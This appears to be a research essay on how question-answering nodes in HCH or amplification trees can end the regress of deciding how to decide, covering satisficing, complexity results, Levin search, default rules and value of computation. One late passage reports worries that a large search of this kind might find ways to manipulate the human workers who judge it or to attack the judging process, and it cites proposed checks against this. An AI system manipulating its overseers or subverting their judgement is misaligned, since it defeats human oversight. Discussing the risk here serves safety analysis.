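Thorstad agreed that people should stop at some level, but he didn't see how a lower standard explains why. Acting without further thought doesn't guarantee even a satisfactory result. Satisficing also raises new questions. A person booking a hotel room this way has to set a maximum price and distance, choose what order to look at hotels in, and decide when to relax her standards. She could deliberate about each of these. A lower standard can also excuse pointless losses. On a strict version of this view, a woman who could sell her house for more money, with no extra delay or risk, does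 nothing wrong by asking for less.

His own proposal, "level separation", is to judge each level separately, still by the standard of choosing the best. A hotel booking is rational if no other booking has a higher expected value. A way of choosing hotels is rational if no other way has a higher expected value after accounting for the time and effort it takes. These judgements can differ, so a rational way of choosing can lead to an irrational booking.

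In Thorstad's view, people face several separate decision problems instead of one infinite problem. They probably face only the first few levels, because they can't act on considerations much higher up. Each problem can have its own best answer. At a high enough level, that answer may be to do nothing, since twelfth-order deliberation, for example, would take too much effort and be too unreliable. People don't need a theory of their own thinking to handle the lower levels, because they can often rely on a feeling that an answer is wrong.

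This is a direct reply to version (b), because a choice of approach no longer has to be justified by the level above. The bathtub node's decision to estimate by volume can be right because volume is a good approach, even if the node never examined the decision. But Thorstad explained what makes a stopping point right without giving the node a way to find one. And because he separated good deliberation from good results, he can't infer that stopping reasonably will lead to a good answer.

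His solution also does little to support Ought's safety argument, in which people endorse every step. If a node stops at the right level but nobody in the tree knows why that level was right, people haven't endorsed that step in any useful sense.

### Taking one's chances

Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, gave up the search for an optimal place to stop. He treated any analysis of a decision as an argument that a fuller analysis can overturn. In his example, he is considering whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car on a work trip. There is a 40% chance that his department will pay for the Alfa. Counting only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, he values the Alfa at 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. The expected value is

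0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4,

which beats the economy car's 2. When he also considers how his head of department will react, the two values fall to 8 and −4. The Alfa is now worth

0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8,

so he should take the economy car. A further consideration could reverse the decision again.

Loui questioned whether it makes sense to call any stopping point optimal, because somebody can always extend the analysis. He ended the regress by accepting a possibly suboptimal choice at the highest level. People can reason about how to reason when it helps, but they don't have to, and at some level "one has to take one's chances".

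Loui illustrated this with an imaginary phone call to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Loui is at the airport and wants help with the car. Raiffa asks him to list every relevant distinction, effect and option. Loui protests that he has no time, so Raiffa tells him to stick to the important ones. Loui asks how important they have to be. Raiffa could reply that they should model the expected value of leaving various considerations out, which would take them up a level. Or he could suggest starting with whatever comes to mind and refining the analysis later. Loui preferred the second reply.

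An unexamined starting point does less harm if the node can correct it. A node that starts with volume, because that was the first idea it produced, can still adjust its estimate to account for the gaps between coins. But correction takes more calls, and the result can depend heavily on when they run out. In the car example, someone who had to decide after the first analysis would rent the Alfa, but would decide against it given a few more minutes.

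Loui admitted that even a good argument for acting now would reopen the problem, because one could always take time to look for a counterargument. He assumed that time runs out. So he showed that a person can reasonably act on an unfinished analysis, but not that the action will turn out well. A good outcome depends on a strategy that avoids both acting too soon and delaying for ever, and Loui thought people should work out in advance which strategies are good. In an HCH tree, somebody would have to do that work before the node receives its question.

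## Is choosing an approach as hard as solving the problem?

In version (c) of the objection, a meta-question is as hard as the problem itself. Harth thought this was roughly true of finding the perfect questions, and a standard argument from computer science supports him, but questions that are far from perfect are often good enough for a node.

### A guide who is never wrong

Suppose a node has to make this formula true by setting each of A, B and C to true or false:

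(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C) and (not A or not C)

Every bracket has to hold. The node could try all 2³ = 8 settings, or it could ask a guide who always knows whether a choice leaves a solution within reach:

1. Is there a solution in which A is true? No, because "not A or C" would then require C to be true, and "not A or not C" would require it to be false. The node sets A to false.
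2. With A false, is there a solution in which B is true? Yes, so the node sets B to true.
3. With A false and B true, is there a solution in which C is true? No, because "not B or not C" would fail. The node sets C to false.

The formula now holds, and the node has solved it with one question per variable. The guide's answers together therefore can't take much less work than solving the formula. If a formula with 100 variables takes at least a million hours to solve, the guide's 100 answers must take about a million hours in total, or 10,000 hours each on average. The same goes for a maze with 100 junctions. Guiding isn't much harder than solving the problem either, because anyone who has a solution can read the next step off it.

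Satisfiability is the problem of making such a formula true. It belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. It is also NP-hard, meaning a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Problems with both properties are called NP-complete. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With every known method, the time needed for the worst formulas grows exponentially.

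Finding the best next step may be even harder than finding a safe one. Many programs for satisfiability pick a variable, try both of its values, and repeat this on whatever remains. The choice of variable matters a great deal. If a formula has no solution because of a contradiction between A, B and C, a program that starts with an unrelated variable D has to find the contradiction twice, once with D true and once with D false. Liberatore (2002), in *Complexity Results on DPLL and Resolution*, proved that picking the variable that leads to the smallest search is at least as hard as satisfiability, and at least as hard as problems that seem to lie beyond NP, which a computer could solve quickly if it got instant answers to a few NP questions.

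Liberatore distinguished choosing the best step from producing a good search overall. The best choice at one step can be very hard to find even when the remaining steps are easy, so a program might find a nearly optimal search without identifying the best step.

### A guide who is often wrong

Suppose instead that a problem requires 20 two-way choices and only one of the 2²⁰ possible paths is right. The node can check a finished path but can't detect a mistake partway through. A guide suggests an option at each choice and is right with probability p. The whole path is right with probability p²⁰, so the node needs 1/p²⁰ independent tries on average.

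| How often each choice is right | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 50% (coin flips) | 1,050,000 |
| 60% | 27,400 |
| 70% | 1,250 |
| 80% | 87 |
| 90% | 8 |
| 100% | 1 |

A guide who is wrong about three choices in ten reduces the number of tries by a factor of almost 840. The node therefore saves work overall even if each suggestion takes several hundred times as much work as a coin flip. Version (c) depends on the assumption that guidance is either as hard to produce as the solution or worthless, and this guide's suggestions are neither.

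*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* measures the difficulty of a search by the logarithm of the expected number of tries. By that measure, the difficulty is 20 bits for a node that flips coins and 10.3 bits for a node with the 70% guide. The guide supplies only about half of the information the node needs, but this removes 99.9% of the expected tries.

Even so, a search that takes far fewer calls than guessing may still need more than a node has. If each choice uses one call, a node with 50 calls can finish only two paths. With the 90% guide, it has a 23% chance of finding the right one. For an even chance, it would need a guide that is right about 94% of the time.

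Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) proved more general versions of this calculation in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*. If a node keeps trying at random, the average number of steps is at most the length of the path divided by the probability of getting the whole path right in one try. For the 70% guide, this is 20 × 1,250 = 25,000 steps. They also gave a systematic search that always finishes within the same number of steps, provided the guide gives the right option a 70% probability at every choice.

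The systematic search explores partial paths in order of their length divided by their probability, lowest first. Length matters because a search that always follows the most probable path may never finish. Suppose the guide gives a 50% chance to an approach that goes on forever without any further choices, and a 25% chance to the right path. A search that ranks paths by probability alone never leaves the endless approach, because its probability stays at 50%. When length is included, the ratio for the endless approach grows with every step, so the search eventually tries something else.

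The researchers tested their methods on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, using a neural network as the fallible guide. The methods were competitive with a leading general-purpose planning program.

### When the guide repeats its mistakes

The 20-choice example assumes that there is only one right path. With more, the search would be shorter. It also assumes that checking a finished path takes no effort, which is roughly true of a formula or a maze, but checking an estimate of how many dimes fit in a bathtub requires filling one. Finally, it assumes that the guide is equally reliable at every choice and that a mistake at one choice doesn't make a mistake at another more likely.

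The most doubtful assumption is that the guide's mistakes are independent from one try to the next. Attias, Gao and Reyzin (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Boolean Satisfiability*, studied how advice about a solution speeds up the search for it, and they assumed that a guide always gives the same answer to the same question. Otherwise, as they pointed out, it would be trivial to improve the odds. For example, a node could ask the 70% guide about each choice 21 times and follow the majority. It would then be right about 97% of the time at each choice and have a 59% chance of getting the whole path right on its first try, after 420 questions.

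Helpers in an HCH tree are copies of the same person, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the guide is always wrong about the same six of the 20 choices. Trying its path again is useless, but the node can try every path that differs from it in one place, then in two places, and so on. It will find the right path after about 41,000 tries on average and 60,460 at most. This is far more than 1,250, but far fewer than the roughly 520,000 an unguided node would need if it never repeated a path. If the guide makes only two fixed mistakes, the node needs at most 211 tries.

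This method works only if the node can change each choice separately, as it can with the variables in a formula. But in many searches, one wrong choice makes all the later advice irrelevant.

Attias and colleagues also considered a guide who knows the correct values of some randomly chosen variables and nothing about the others. This helps because one value can settle several more. In the formula with A, B and C, if B is known to be true, then C must be false, and therefore A must be false too. For formulas with at most three variables per bracket, they used this kind of guidance to improve the guaranteed running time of one of the best known methods. With 100 variables, learning about 10% of the values reduces the main term in the guarantee from about 4 × 10¹¹ to 4 × 10⁸. When the guide knows half of the values, the time no longer grows exponentially. These guarantees cover even the worst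 formulas.

### Signs of progress

The search in the 20-choice example is unusually hard because the node gets no feedback until the end. If a node flipping coins could tell after ten choices whether it was on the right path, it would need about 1,024 tries to get halfway and another 1,024 to finish, instead of more than a million.

Signs of progress can help even when most of them are misleading. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) describes a search with 100 two-way choices and a single solution. After 50 choices, 1,000 of the possible positions carry a clue, but only one of these leads to the solution. Without the clues, the search may have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. A search that first finds all the clues and then explores beyond each of them visits at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ positions, which makes it hundreds of billions of times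 shorter.

Their own method starts a new search from every position it reaches and divides its time between these searches according to how promising each starting position looks. In the best case, a search that would take T steps takes about q times the q-th root of T, where q is the number of useful restarting points. If T is a million and there are two such points, the search takes about 2,000 steps. The speedup shrinks if the ratings are poor, and *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026) addresses how to produce them.

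A node in an ordinary search often gets signs of whether its approach is working, such as a lemma that turns out to be true or a partial estimate that agrees with another. These signs expose a bad approach early, so the initial choice doesn't have to be nearly as good as it would without them.

### Planning how to think

Metareasoning is reasoning about what to think about next. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, examines how hard it is to do this optimally in three settings.

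In one example, a newspaper company has five hours of computing time to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much money any amount of time would save in each city. It does best by spending three hours on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units of money. With six hours, it should instead spend all the time on the third city, which saves 4 units. Finding the best division of the time is NP-complete, even when the savings are perfectly predictable and a graph of savings against time is made of straight segments.

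In another setting, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at one of three sites, or not dig at all, and has limited time to test the sites before choosing. Deciding which option to test first is NP-hard in general. It is still NP-hard when the robot can test each option at most once and every option is worth −1, 0 or 1.

The last setting is the closest to "what should I try next?" A robot comes to a gap in the floor and has to find out, by asking questions, whether it is a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If the robot has time for only one question, it should ask whether it is inside a building, because a yes would prove that the gap is a staircase. Dropping a small object and listening for it to land could never identify the gap on its own. But if the robot has time for two questions, it should start by dropping the object. If it hears the object land, it should then ask whether it is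 inside a building. Otherwise, it should ask whether it can walk around the gap.

The value of a question can therefore depend on what the robot can ask afterwards. Choosing such questions well is NP-hard even when the true state of the world fixes every answer. In general it is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most researchers believe some of these problems are harder than anything in NP.

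These theorems show that optimal metareasoning can be hard, but version (c) is about how hard it is compared with the original problem. If the newspaper company works in whole hours, there are only 21 ways to divide five hours among three cities, and a clerk could check them all. Finding the best routes for three fleets of trucks is much more work.

Conitzer and Sandholm also noted that they had proved only a weak form of NP-completeness for this setting, so methods could still exist that are fast unless the numbers are huge. A fast method is already available if each extra hour in a city saves less than the hour before. A node's main difficulty is that it doesn't know how much each subquestion would gain from a given number of calls. If it did know, a computer could find the best way to divide 50 calls between ten subquestions with about 12,000 additions.

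### Planning about planning

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Christopher Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) compares the two levels directly. It considers an agent whose actions have partly random results. At every step, the agent can follow its current plan or accept a penalty to let its planning program run longer. The paper proves that making this choice optimally takes at most polynomially more time than running the planning program to the end.

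This limit is loose. If the planning program takes a million steps, a method whose time grows with the square of that number takes a million times as long. The proof also begins by running the planning program until it finishes, and by then the agent already has its plan. The researchers called optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" for these reasons, and because it leads back to the regress.

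They then tested a rough version on an agent that had to cross a 100-by-100 grid while winds pushed it around. The agent assumed that it would think for only one more round, and it estimated the benefit from how much the previous round had helped. In the simplest grid, the starting plan incurred more than ten times the penalty of the best one, so thinking could help a lot. There, the rough method did better than every fixed schedule of thinking they tested, whatever the penalties for thinking and acting. It gained little in a grid where the wind blew the agent away from its goal while it thought. In both grids, the agent decided whether to keep thinking without first solving the planning problem, which the optimal method may have to do.

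*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* objects more broadly that an agent can't avoid a hard search by accounting for the effort of evaluating its options, because it must still search the same options for a maximum. Instead of looking for the option with the highest value, U, it looks for the one with the highest U − C, where C is a penalty for that effort. The paper says this second problem is "typically harder" but gives no proof.

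The criticism is convincing if the agent needs an exact answer. To find the highest U − C among 1,000 approaches, it has to know both U and C for each, whereas the original problem required only U. But the bathtub node can instead list five approaches and discard the ones that look slow. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that perfect metareasoning will often do worse than none, because the agent could have reached the same solution with less computation, but that some metareasoning can do better than either extreme. It compares partial metareasoning to a common way of training models, which estimates the best direction for each adjustment from a small sample of the data. The estimates are noisy, but using them often works better than calculating the direction exactly or choosing it at random.

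### Worst cases and ordinary problems

When a problem is NP-hard, no known method is fast on every instance, but the slow instances may be few or many. Satisfiability programs regularly solve formulas with tens of thousands of variables from tasks such as checking computer chip designs. These programs must repeatedly pick a variable. Finding the best pick is at least as hard as finding a solution, but quick rules are often good enough. No single rule is best for every formula. Choosing between rules is a case of the formal problem known as algorithm selection, and *Learning to select branching rules in the DPLL procedure for satisfiability* (Lagoudakis and Littman, 2001) looks at ways to automate that choice.

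The success of these programs doesn't show that a node will do well on an unfamiliar problem. Formulas from chip design have a lot of structure that a quick rule can exploit. A problem that nobody knows how to split may also have structure, but nobody has recognised it yet.

Worst-case results are even less informative about a single problem. Goldbach's conjecture is one statement, not a family of larger and larger ones, so a theorem about NP-hardness can't be used to predict how long it will take to find a good approach to it. The time depends on how good the hunches are, and they may be worse than chance. If a guide were right about only 40% of the choices in the 20-choice example, a node that followed it would need about 91 million tries, 87 times as many as it would need by flipping coins.

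## Can a cheap default rule end the regress?

A node can end the chain of questions by following a default rule, a fixed procedure for choosing the next step without deliberation. The bathtub node did this when it had helpers apply all five approaches instead of asking which was best.

A default rule answers version (a) of the objection, because a node that follows one raises no further question. Some rules also partly answer version (b), because they come with a guarantee about how long the search will take. But the guaranteed time can be far longer than any budget allows.

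### Choosing at random

The simplest rule is to pick an approach at random. If a node has ten approaches and only one works, finding it takes ten picks on average, or 5.5 if the rule never repeats an approach.

Choosing at random takes no thought, but it doesn't shorten a search. In the search with 20 two-way choices and one right path, a node could pick the first ten choices at random and then try all 1,024 ways of making the other ten. Only one in 1,024 of those random picks is right, so the node still needs about a million tries in total.

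The node also needs a rule for when to give up. Suppose one of ten methods solves a problem in 1,000 steps and the other nine never finish. A node that picks a method at random and sticks with it has a 90% chance of never finishing. If it gives up after 1,000 steps and picks again, it needs ten picks on average, or 10,000 steps. The right limit is usually unknown, but Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that a fixed schedule of shorter and longer attempts does almost as well. It increases the expected number of steps only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the total.

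### Taking turns

Instead of picking one method, the node can give all ten a step each in turn. The price of this is easy to work out. Suppose a method needs T steps and receives a share p of the time. After t steps in total, it has had p × t steps of its own, so it finishes when

p × t = T, or t = T/p.

With ten equal shares, p is 0.1, and the method that needs 1,000 steps finishes after about 10,000 steps in total, even if the other nine never finish. The node never has to identify the good method.

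Taking turns protects against choosing a very slow method, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the methods differ. If the other nine each need 1,500 steps, a node that picks one method at random and sticks with it takes 1,450 steps on average, and taking turns is about seven times slower. If the other nine each need a million steps, picking one at random takes about 900,000 steps on average, and taking turns is about 90 times faster.

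The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose the node gives half of its time to one favoured method and splits the rest equally among the other nine. If the favourite is the method that needs 1,000 steps, it finishes in 2,000. If that method is one of the others, it takes 18,000. The node can therefore act on a guess without first asking whether the guess is right, because a wrong guess takes at most 1.8 times as long as equal shares would.

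In a tree, different workers can run the methods at the same time, so sharing uses up calls rather than hours. But calls are limited too. A node that splits 50 calls equally among ten methods can give each only five, and if even the best method needs six, none of them will finish.

### Unfinished work

Taking turns also assumes that each method can stop and later resume where it left off. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) shows why this matters with a story about two watchmakers who build watches with 1,000 parts and must often stop to answer the phone. Whenever Tempus stops, his unfinished watch falls apart. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, so he loses only the group he is working on. If the chance of a call is 1% for each part added, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. His estimate counts the work Hora loses but not the work he completes,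 and including both gives a figure closer to 2,000.

People who work on a problem in short turns are in Tempus's position if their progress exists only in their heads. Good notes help, but Harth's translation problem limits how much of that progress the notes can preserve.

Another solution is to start again with a larger allowance. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes this procedure for computer programs. The searcher sets a small total time limit, gives every method its share, and doubles the limit and restarts if none succeeds. With ten equal shares, the method that needs 1,000 steps succeeds when the limit reaches 16,384. All the rounds together take at most 32,767 steps, compared with 10,000 if the methods can pause. In general, restarting takes less than four times as many steps as pausing, which is a small increase if the alternative is losing all progress at each interruption.

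### Looping over open workspaces

Ought needed a default rule for one of its designs. In most of its schemes, a workspace closes once its question is answered, so a mistake stays in the tree. In the "persistent" version, every workspace stays open and later workers can improve the answer. Because each worker sees only one workspace, an algorithm has to choose which one to improve next.

Ought suggested that looping over all the workspaces may be enough in theory if the aim is only to reach good answers eventually, but that the choice of which workspace to visit next might greatly affect efficiency in practice. Suppose a tree has 1,000 workspaces and a corrected figure has to pass up through five of them. If the loop visits the higher ones first, it makes only one correction per round and takes nearly 5,000 visits where five would do.

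Ought's design avoids most of this waste by marking a workspace as "stale" when something it depends on changes. A loop that visits only stale workspaces would need just five visits. But the marks don't show where a new idea would help.

A loop can also fall further behind with each round. If every visit opens one new subquestion, the number of workspaces doubles each round. After 20 rounds there are more than a million, and all the others have to be visited before anybody returns to the original question. Ought's tentative solution was to give each new workspace a small part of the budget and increase it later, but somebody or something has to decide which ones get more.

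### Running every possible method

So far, the node has had a list of methods to choose from. A critic can object that drawing up the list was the hard part. Levin's universal search avoids this problem by putting every possible computer program on the list.

Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, starts with two programs. If a computer runs both at half speed and stops when either finds an answer, it takes at most twice as long as the faster program would alone. With infinitely many programs, equal shares would be zero, so shorter programs get more time. A program of l bits gets a share of 2⁻ˡ, so each extra bit halves its share. The computer checks every output and discards the wrong ones, since most programs produce nonsense or never stop.

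By the formula for sharing time, a program that needs T steps finishes within about

T/2⁻ˡ = 2ˡ × T

steps. The factor 2ˡ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem it has to solve. Levin, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, a very short paper from 1973, stated the general result for all problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Apart from a constant factor and a small added term, no other method is faster.

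The search includes every method, so nobody has to choose one, which seems to answer the regress completely. But the constant factor makes the search useless in this form, as Hutter acknowledges. A program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen typed characters, has a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Even if the program needed only one step, a computer running a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish the search.

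A constant factor matters less as problems get larger, but it may still matter until they take an enormous number of steps to solve. Suppose a 100-bit program solves problems of size n in n² steps, while trying every solution takes 2ⁿ steps. Universal search then takes 2¹⁰⁰ × n² steps, so it becomes faster than trying every solution when n reaches 114, where both take more than 10³⁴ steps.

The result is even less useful for a single problem such as Goldbach's conjecture, where the constant never becomes negligible. If the conjecture has a proof, one of the programs on the list prints it, and that program's length depends on the length of the proof. Universal search could find the program, but for a long proof this would be little better than trying every possible text.

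Practical versions reduce the constant by using a language in which useful programs are short, or by reusing parts of programs that solved earlier problems. Shortening the right program from 100 bits to 60 makes the search about a trillion times faster. But the search then depends on rules acquired from experience, which the default was supposed to work without.

### A tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers

Rohin Shah disagreed with Harth's decision to leave brute force out of his argument. He replied that iterated amplification aims to approximate a massive tree, perhaps with 2¹⁰⁰ workers. He didn't expect reasoning in such a tree to resemble one person's thinking, and he thought something closer to brute force became much more feasible at that scale.

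If each worker consults two others, a tree with 99 layers below the top has about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which is too many to run. With perfect distillation, the trained model gains a layer in each round of amplification, so it needs only 99 rounds to match the tree. Shah allowed for imperfect distillation by supposing that it might take 100 times as many rounds, or about 10,000.

His reply succeeds against Harth's argument if a search has 20 steps and 10²⁰ possible sequences of questions, because a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers has enough workers to put more than ten billion on each sequence.

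But the tree doesn't get much further. With ten options per step, a 30-step search has 10³⁰ possible sequences, which leaves about one worker to carry out and check each one. A 31-step search has about eight times as many sequences as the tree has workers. If carrying out and checking a sequence takes 1,000 workers, the limit falls to 27 steps. A larger tree adds little, because each further step requires ten times as many workers, or between three and four more doublings. The smaller tree that Shah also mentioned, with a billion workers, could cover only nine steps.

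Distillation is a more serious difficulty, because 99 rounds is a small number only if each round succeeds. A tree of this size could solve any formula with 100 variables by trying both values of each variable. After perfect distillation, the model would solve such formulas at once. No known method is fast on the worst formulas, so training probably couldn't produce such a model. Training would have a better chance on problems whose answers follow a pattern, but then the model would succeed by learning the pattern and not by brute force.

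### A safe that clicks

Signs of progress also greatly reduce the number of tries a default rule needs. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, for a total of 10²⁰ combinations. A burglar trying them blindly needs 50 billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 tries.

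The same holds for the 30-step search with ten options per step. The number of tries depends on how often the searcher gets a reliable signal:

| When a signal comes | Most tries needed |
|---|---|
| After every step | 300 |
| After every 3 steps | 10,000 |
| After every 5 steps | 600,000 |
| After every 10 steps | 30 billion |
| After every 15 steps | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Only at the end | 10³⁰ |

Someone searching a modest tree could finish by trying the options in any order if they got a signal after every step. If the signal came only every ten steps, they would need 30 billion tries, or about 860,000 years of work at 15 minutes per try. An extra signal therefore often helps more than a better rule for choosing what to try.

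When several leads look equally good, simple rules are hard to beat. Orseau and colleagues proved a limit for searches made up of two-way choices. Suppose there are ten promising positions, counting the start, and the solution is equally likely to be anywhere within ten choices of any of them. Every method, random or systematic, must then visit at least 5,632 positions on average. A node that searches below all ten without ranking them visits at most 20,470. In this situation, even the best possible answer to "which lead should I follow?" could shorten the search by a factor of about four at most.

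A fixed rule can also change the shares of time as the search goes on. In one method from *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, a program sorts the positions it has reached into regions, such as the rooms of a building. It gives each new position a weight of 1 divided by the number of positions known in its region. The first few positions in a new room therefore get a lot of time and the thousandth position in an old room gets very little, so the program moves on from an unproductive area without a separate decision to do so.

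### "You can pick randomly"

Splitting a search this way may be unsafe as well as slow. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, doubted that many workers with a day each could together do advanced science safely. He worried, among other things, that a large enough tree of workers might in effect search for whatever the workers approve of. He expected such a search to find ways of manipulating the workers, who "are not secure systems".

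In the comments, Christiano considered problems that people solve by a flash of insight. He suggested that a tree could replace the insight with a brute-force search, perhaps over the kinds of ideas a person would have. He warned that this adds a powerful optimiser to the system, which might find a solution that attacks the process for judging solutions.

Another commenter raised three objections. First, the workers need a way to divide up the possible solutions so that together they cover all of them, which isn't always possible. Second, brute force is too slow to compete with other systems. Third, a more selective search can avoid dangerous solutions from the start, whereas brute force considers them all.

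Christiano replied to the first objection, "You can pick randomly." This is a good answer because random picking removes the need to coordinate workers and only about doubles the average number of tries. If one of 1,000 solutions is right, workers who pick at random need 1,000 tries on average, and workers who never repeat a solution need about 500.

He answered the second by saying that the tree only provides answers for the model to learn from and isn't meant to be competitive, so a slower tree mainly means more rounds of training. This answer has the same weakness as Shah's, because it relies on the model being able to learn what the search found.

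On the third point, Christiano agreed that random search merely reduces the problem of finding a good solution to the problem of securely judging whether a solution is good. That is a large concession, because judging gets harder as the search gets longer. Suppose only one of 10³⁰ sequences is right, and the judge wrongly accepts one bad sequence in a million. In a search through all of them, the judge would accept about 10²⁴ bad sequences. If reliable signals cut the search to 300 tries, the chance of accepting a bad solution at the same error rate is about 0.03%.

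Christiano hoped that the judging could be secure because the tree can put far more work into judging a solution than into finding it. Ought also proposed a command that lets a node inspect the whole tree of workspaces and check, for example, whether any part of it searched through more than a million options. This could detect brute force, but the node would still have to find out whether the search had produced anything harmful.

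### Short lists and complete lists

For a node with 50 calls, a default rule is often good enough if the list of options is short. Suppose there are ten approaches, exactly one works, and trying and checking each one takes four calls. Going through them in random order takes 22 calls on average and 40 at most. A perfect answer to "which approach should I try?" would save 18 calls on average, so the node shouldn't use more than 18 calls to answer that question. Value of computation is the general method for weighing such savings against the calls needed to get them.

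If each approach takes ten calls instead, the node can try only five of the ten approaches and has a 50% chance of success. With 100 approaches at four calls each, it can try 12 and has a 12% chance. In both cases, a good answer to the meta-question is worth much more, because the default rule fails at least half the time.

The first case also gives a partial answer to version (b). The node's decision to stop asking is justified because the rule is guaranteed in advance to succeed within 40 calls, whichever approach is right. But this guarantee holds only if the list contains an approach that works. If none of the bathtub node's five approaches had worked, neither taking turns nor choosing at random would have helped. Levin's list avoids this problem because it contains every program, but going through it would take more computation than any node has available.

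## Do the stakes shrink at each higher level?

Version (b) of the objection is much weaker if little depends on the choice at which a node stops asking. The stakes of a question are the difference in the final result between answering it well and answering it by the default rule. The second reply to the regress is that the stakes shrink at each higher level, so a rough answer is soon good enough. Thorstad relied on this idea when he doubted that people face an endless series of decisions.

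The node with ten approaches at four calls each, only one of which works, needs 22 calls on average if it tries them in random order. A perfect choice would need only four, so the stakes at level 1 are 18 calls. If the node's usual way of answering, perhaps by recalling similar problems, rules out five approaches, the average falls to 12 calls, and a perfect way of choosing could save only eight more at level 2. If some thought about how to choose would rule out eight approaches instead of five, the average would fall to six calls, leaving only two to save at level 3.

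The stakes fall from 18 to 8 to 2 because the usual answer at each level already gains part of what a perfect answer would. If it gains a share g, then

stakes at the next level = (1 − g) × stakes at this level.

In the example, g is 10/18, or 56%, at level 1 and 6/8, or 75%, at level 2. If the usual answer is no worse than not asking, the stakes can't grow, because a question about how to choose can at best lead to a perfect choice. But they shrink only if g is above zero.

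### The value of one more question

A meta-question is worth asking only if it saves more calls than it uses. Suppose each one uses three calls, and the level-1 question saves ten, the level-2 question saves another six, and the level-3 question can save at most two. The first two have net gains of seven and three calls, but the third would use more calls than it saves, so the node should stop at level 2.

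The general measure is the value of computation, which Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, credit to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. It is the expected improvement in the final decision from a piece of thinking, minus its cost. For a question q,

VOC(q) = E[value of the best action after q and the best follow-ups] − value of the best action now − expected cost of q and the follow-ups,

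where E means the average over the answers the node might get. A node should ask the question with the highest VOC, and act when no question has a VOC above zero.

Working out the best follow-ups is a planning problem of its own. The short-sighted rule avoids it by treating each question as if it were the last:

VOC₁(q) = E[value of the best action after q] − value of the best action now − cost of q.

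This rule tends to stop too early, because it often takes more than one answer to change a decision. In an example adapted from *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), approach A works half the time, while approach B works either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. Success is worth 1, and each trial of B subtracts 0.001. If the first trial succeeds, B becomes the better choice. A second success would only strengthen the case for B, and a failure would make the two approaches look equally good, so no single further trial is worth the 0.001. If the first trial fails, the same reasoning keeps the node with A. The short-sighted rule therefore stops after one trial and gains about 0.027 on average compared with choosing A immediately. A node that continues until successes and failures differ by five gains about 0.064.

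The short-sighted rule gives the best result when each extra step of thinking helps less than the one before. In a test by Callaway and colleagues, a program had to predict which of two outcomes would happen. It could first look at up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. Whenever the best policy was to look at more than one piece, a learned rule scored between 6.78% and 35.8% higher than the short-sighted rule.

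Even a rule with this flaw can be useful. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the rule's assumption doesn't hold in general, but still used the rule in a program for the board game Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions in the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

The stakes also limit how much thinking is worthwhile. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. With stakes of 18 calls and three calls per question, the node should ask at most six level-1 questions on average. At level 3, where only two calls are at stake, the limit is two-thirds of a question.

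The limit applies only to the average. In the example with A and B, successes and failures can stay nearly equal for a long time. The next trial then still looks worthwhile, even after the trials have used more resources than the decision was ever worth.

The value of a question also depends on the node's fallback option. In another example from Hay and colleagues, one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, a second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out what either is worth subtracts 0.2 from the node's total. A third option has a known value. If that value is very low, the node should investigate the first option, which might turn out to be better than the second. If the known value is 1, the node should investigate the second option, because it can take the third if the second turns out to be worth 0.25. Changing only the default rule can therefore change which meta-question is worth asking.

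### The cost of all the levels

Even if every level is worth a little thought, an endless series of small costs can have a finite total. If work on the problem costs C and each level costs a fraction r of the level below, the total is

C + rC + r²C + … = C/(1 − r), provided r is less than 1.

With r = 0.1, all the higher levels add only 11% to the number of calls used on the problem. A node with 50 calls could use 45 on the problem and five on the higher levels. With r = 0.5, it would have only 25 calls for the problem, and with r = 0.9, only five. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, so no finite number of calls is enough.

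Calls come in whole numbers, though. With r = 0.1, the node would have 4.5 calls for level 1 and 0.45 for level 2, which isn't enough for even one call. If every question takes at least one call, infinitely many levels take infinitely many calls. The series therefore shows only that a node has enough calls for a few levels if each uses far fewer than the last, after which it has to follow a default rule.

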